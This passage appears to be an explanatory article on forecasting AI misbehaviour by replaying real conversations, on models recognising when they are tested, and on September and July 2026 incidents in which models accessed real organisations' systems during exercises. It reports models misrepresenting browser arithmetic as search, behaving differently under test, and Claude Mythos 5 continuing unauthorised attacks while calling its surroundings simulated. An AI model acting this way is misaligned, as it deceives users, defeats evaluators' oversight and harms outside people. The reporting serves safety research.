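The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while presenting this as a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as predicted. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to users' messages from its own real conversations. Because the messages were real, any remaining difference in behavior had to come from the simulation. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them no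 forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the replies and the software used in ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. A developer can run the same check on the current model before forecasting the next one.

The method has two limits even when the replies are accurate. If a grader misses half the cases of some misbehaviour, it does so both before and after release, so the forecast still looks accurate. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

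Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a new model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. When OpenAI's researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's employees, they used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to online services. A third model compared real and simulated continuations to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original session becomes less useful when the new model takes a different approach, much as a reconstructed street becomes less reliable away from the recorded route.

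Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car's brakes, a language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, so part of the reality gap can come from the controller itself.

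Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%.

If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%,

or 16 times as high.

These recognition rates are realistic. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of the records in each of six groups of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

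A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. The model mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of runs designed to detect scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), 1.2% of runs designed to detect cheating on tasks, and 0.018% of real conversations. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results.

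Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem, but it can only test situations similar to those in the records. To test other situations, testers have to invent a convincing setting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated deployments from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The scenarios vary factors such as how much autonomy the model has and whether it faces replacement. None of the tested models could reliably distinguish records of these simulations from records of real use.

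### Real systems mistaken for simulations

The opposite mistake can do direct harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic at first took such statements to explain the incidents. It then reran the model from points in the incident record, altering the evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. During the incident, it had several times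 responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether or not the systems were real. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. When it built a simulated one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of those runs, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so some of the failures may be false alarms. The rates also can't be used to estimate harm in real use, because the testing software tried to provoke misbehaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise. The newer models concluded less often that they were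 in a simulation, but this doesn't fully explain their lower rates, because even when they did, they were less likely than Mythos 5 to take a severe action.

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises. Some of these actions were directed at real people. In the most serious case, which again involved Mythos 5, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that real people were involved.

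In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack and draws wider lessons for overseeing such models.
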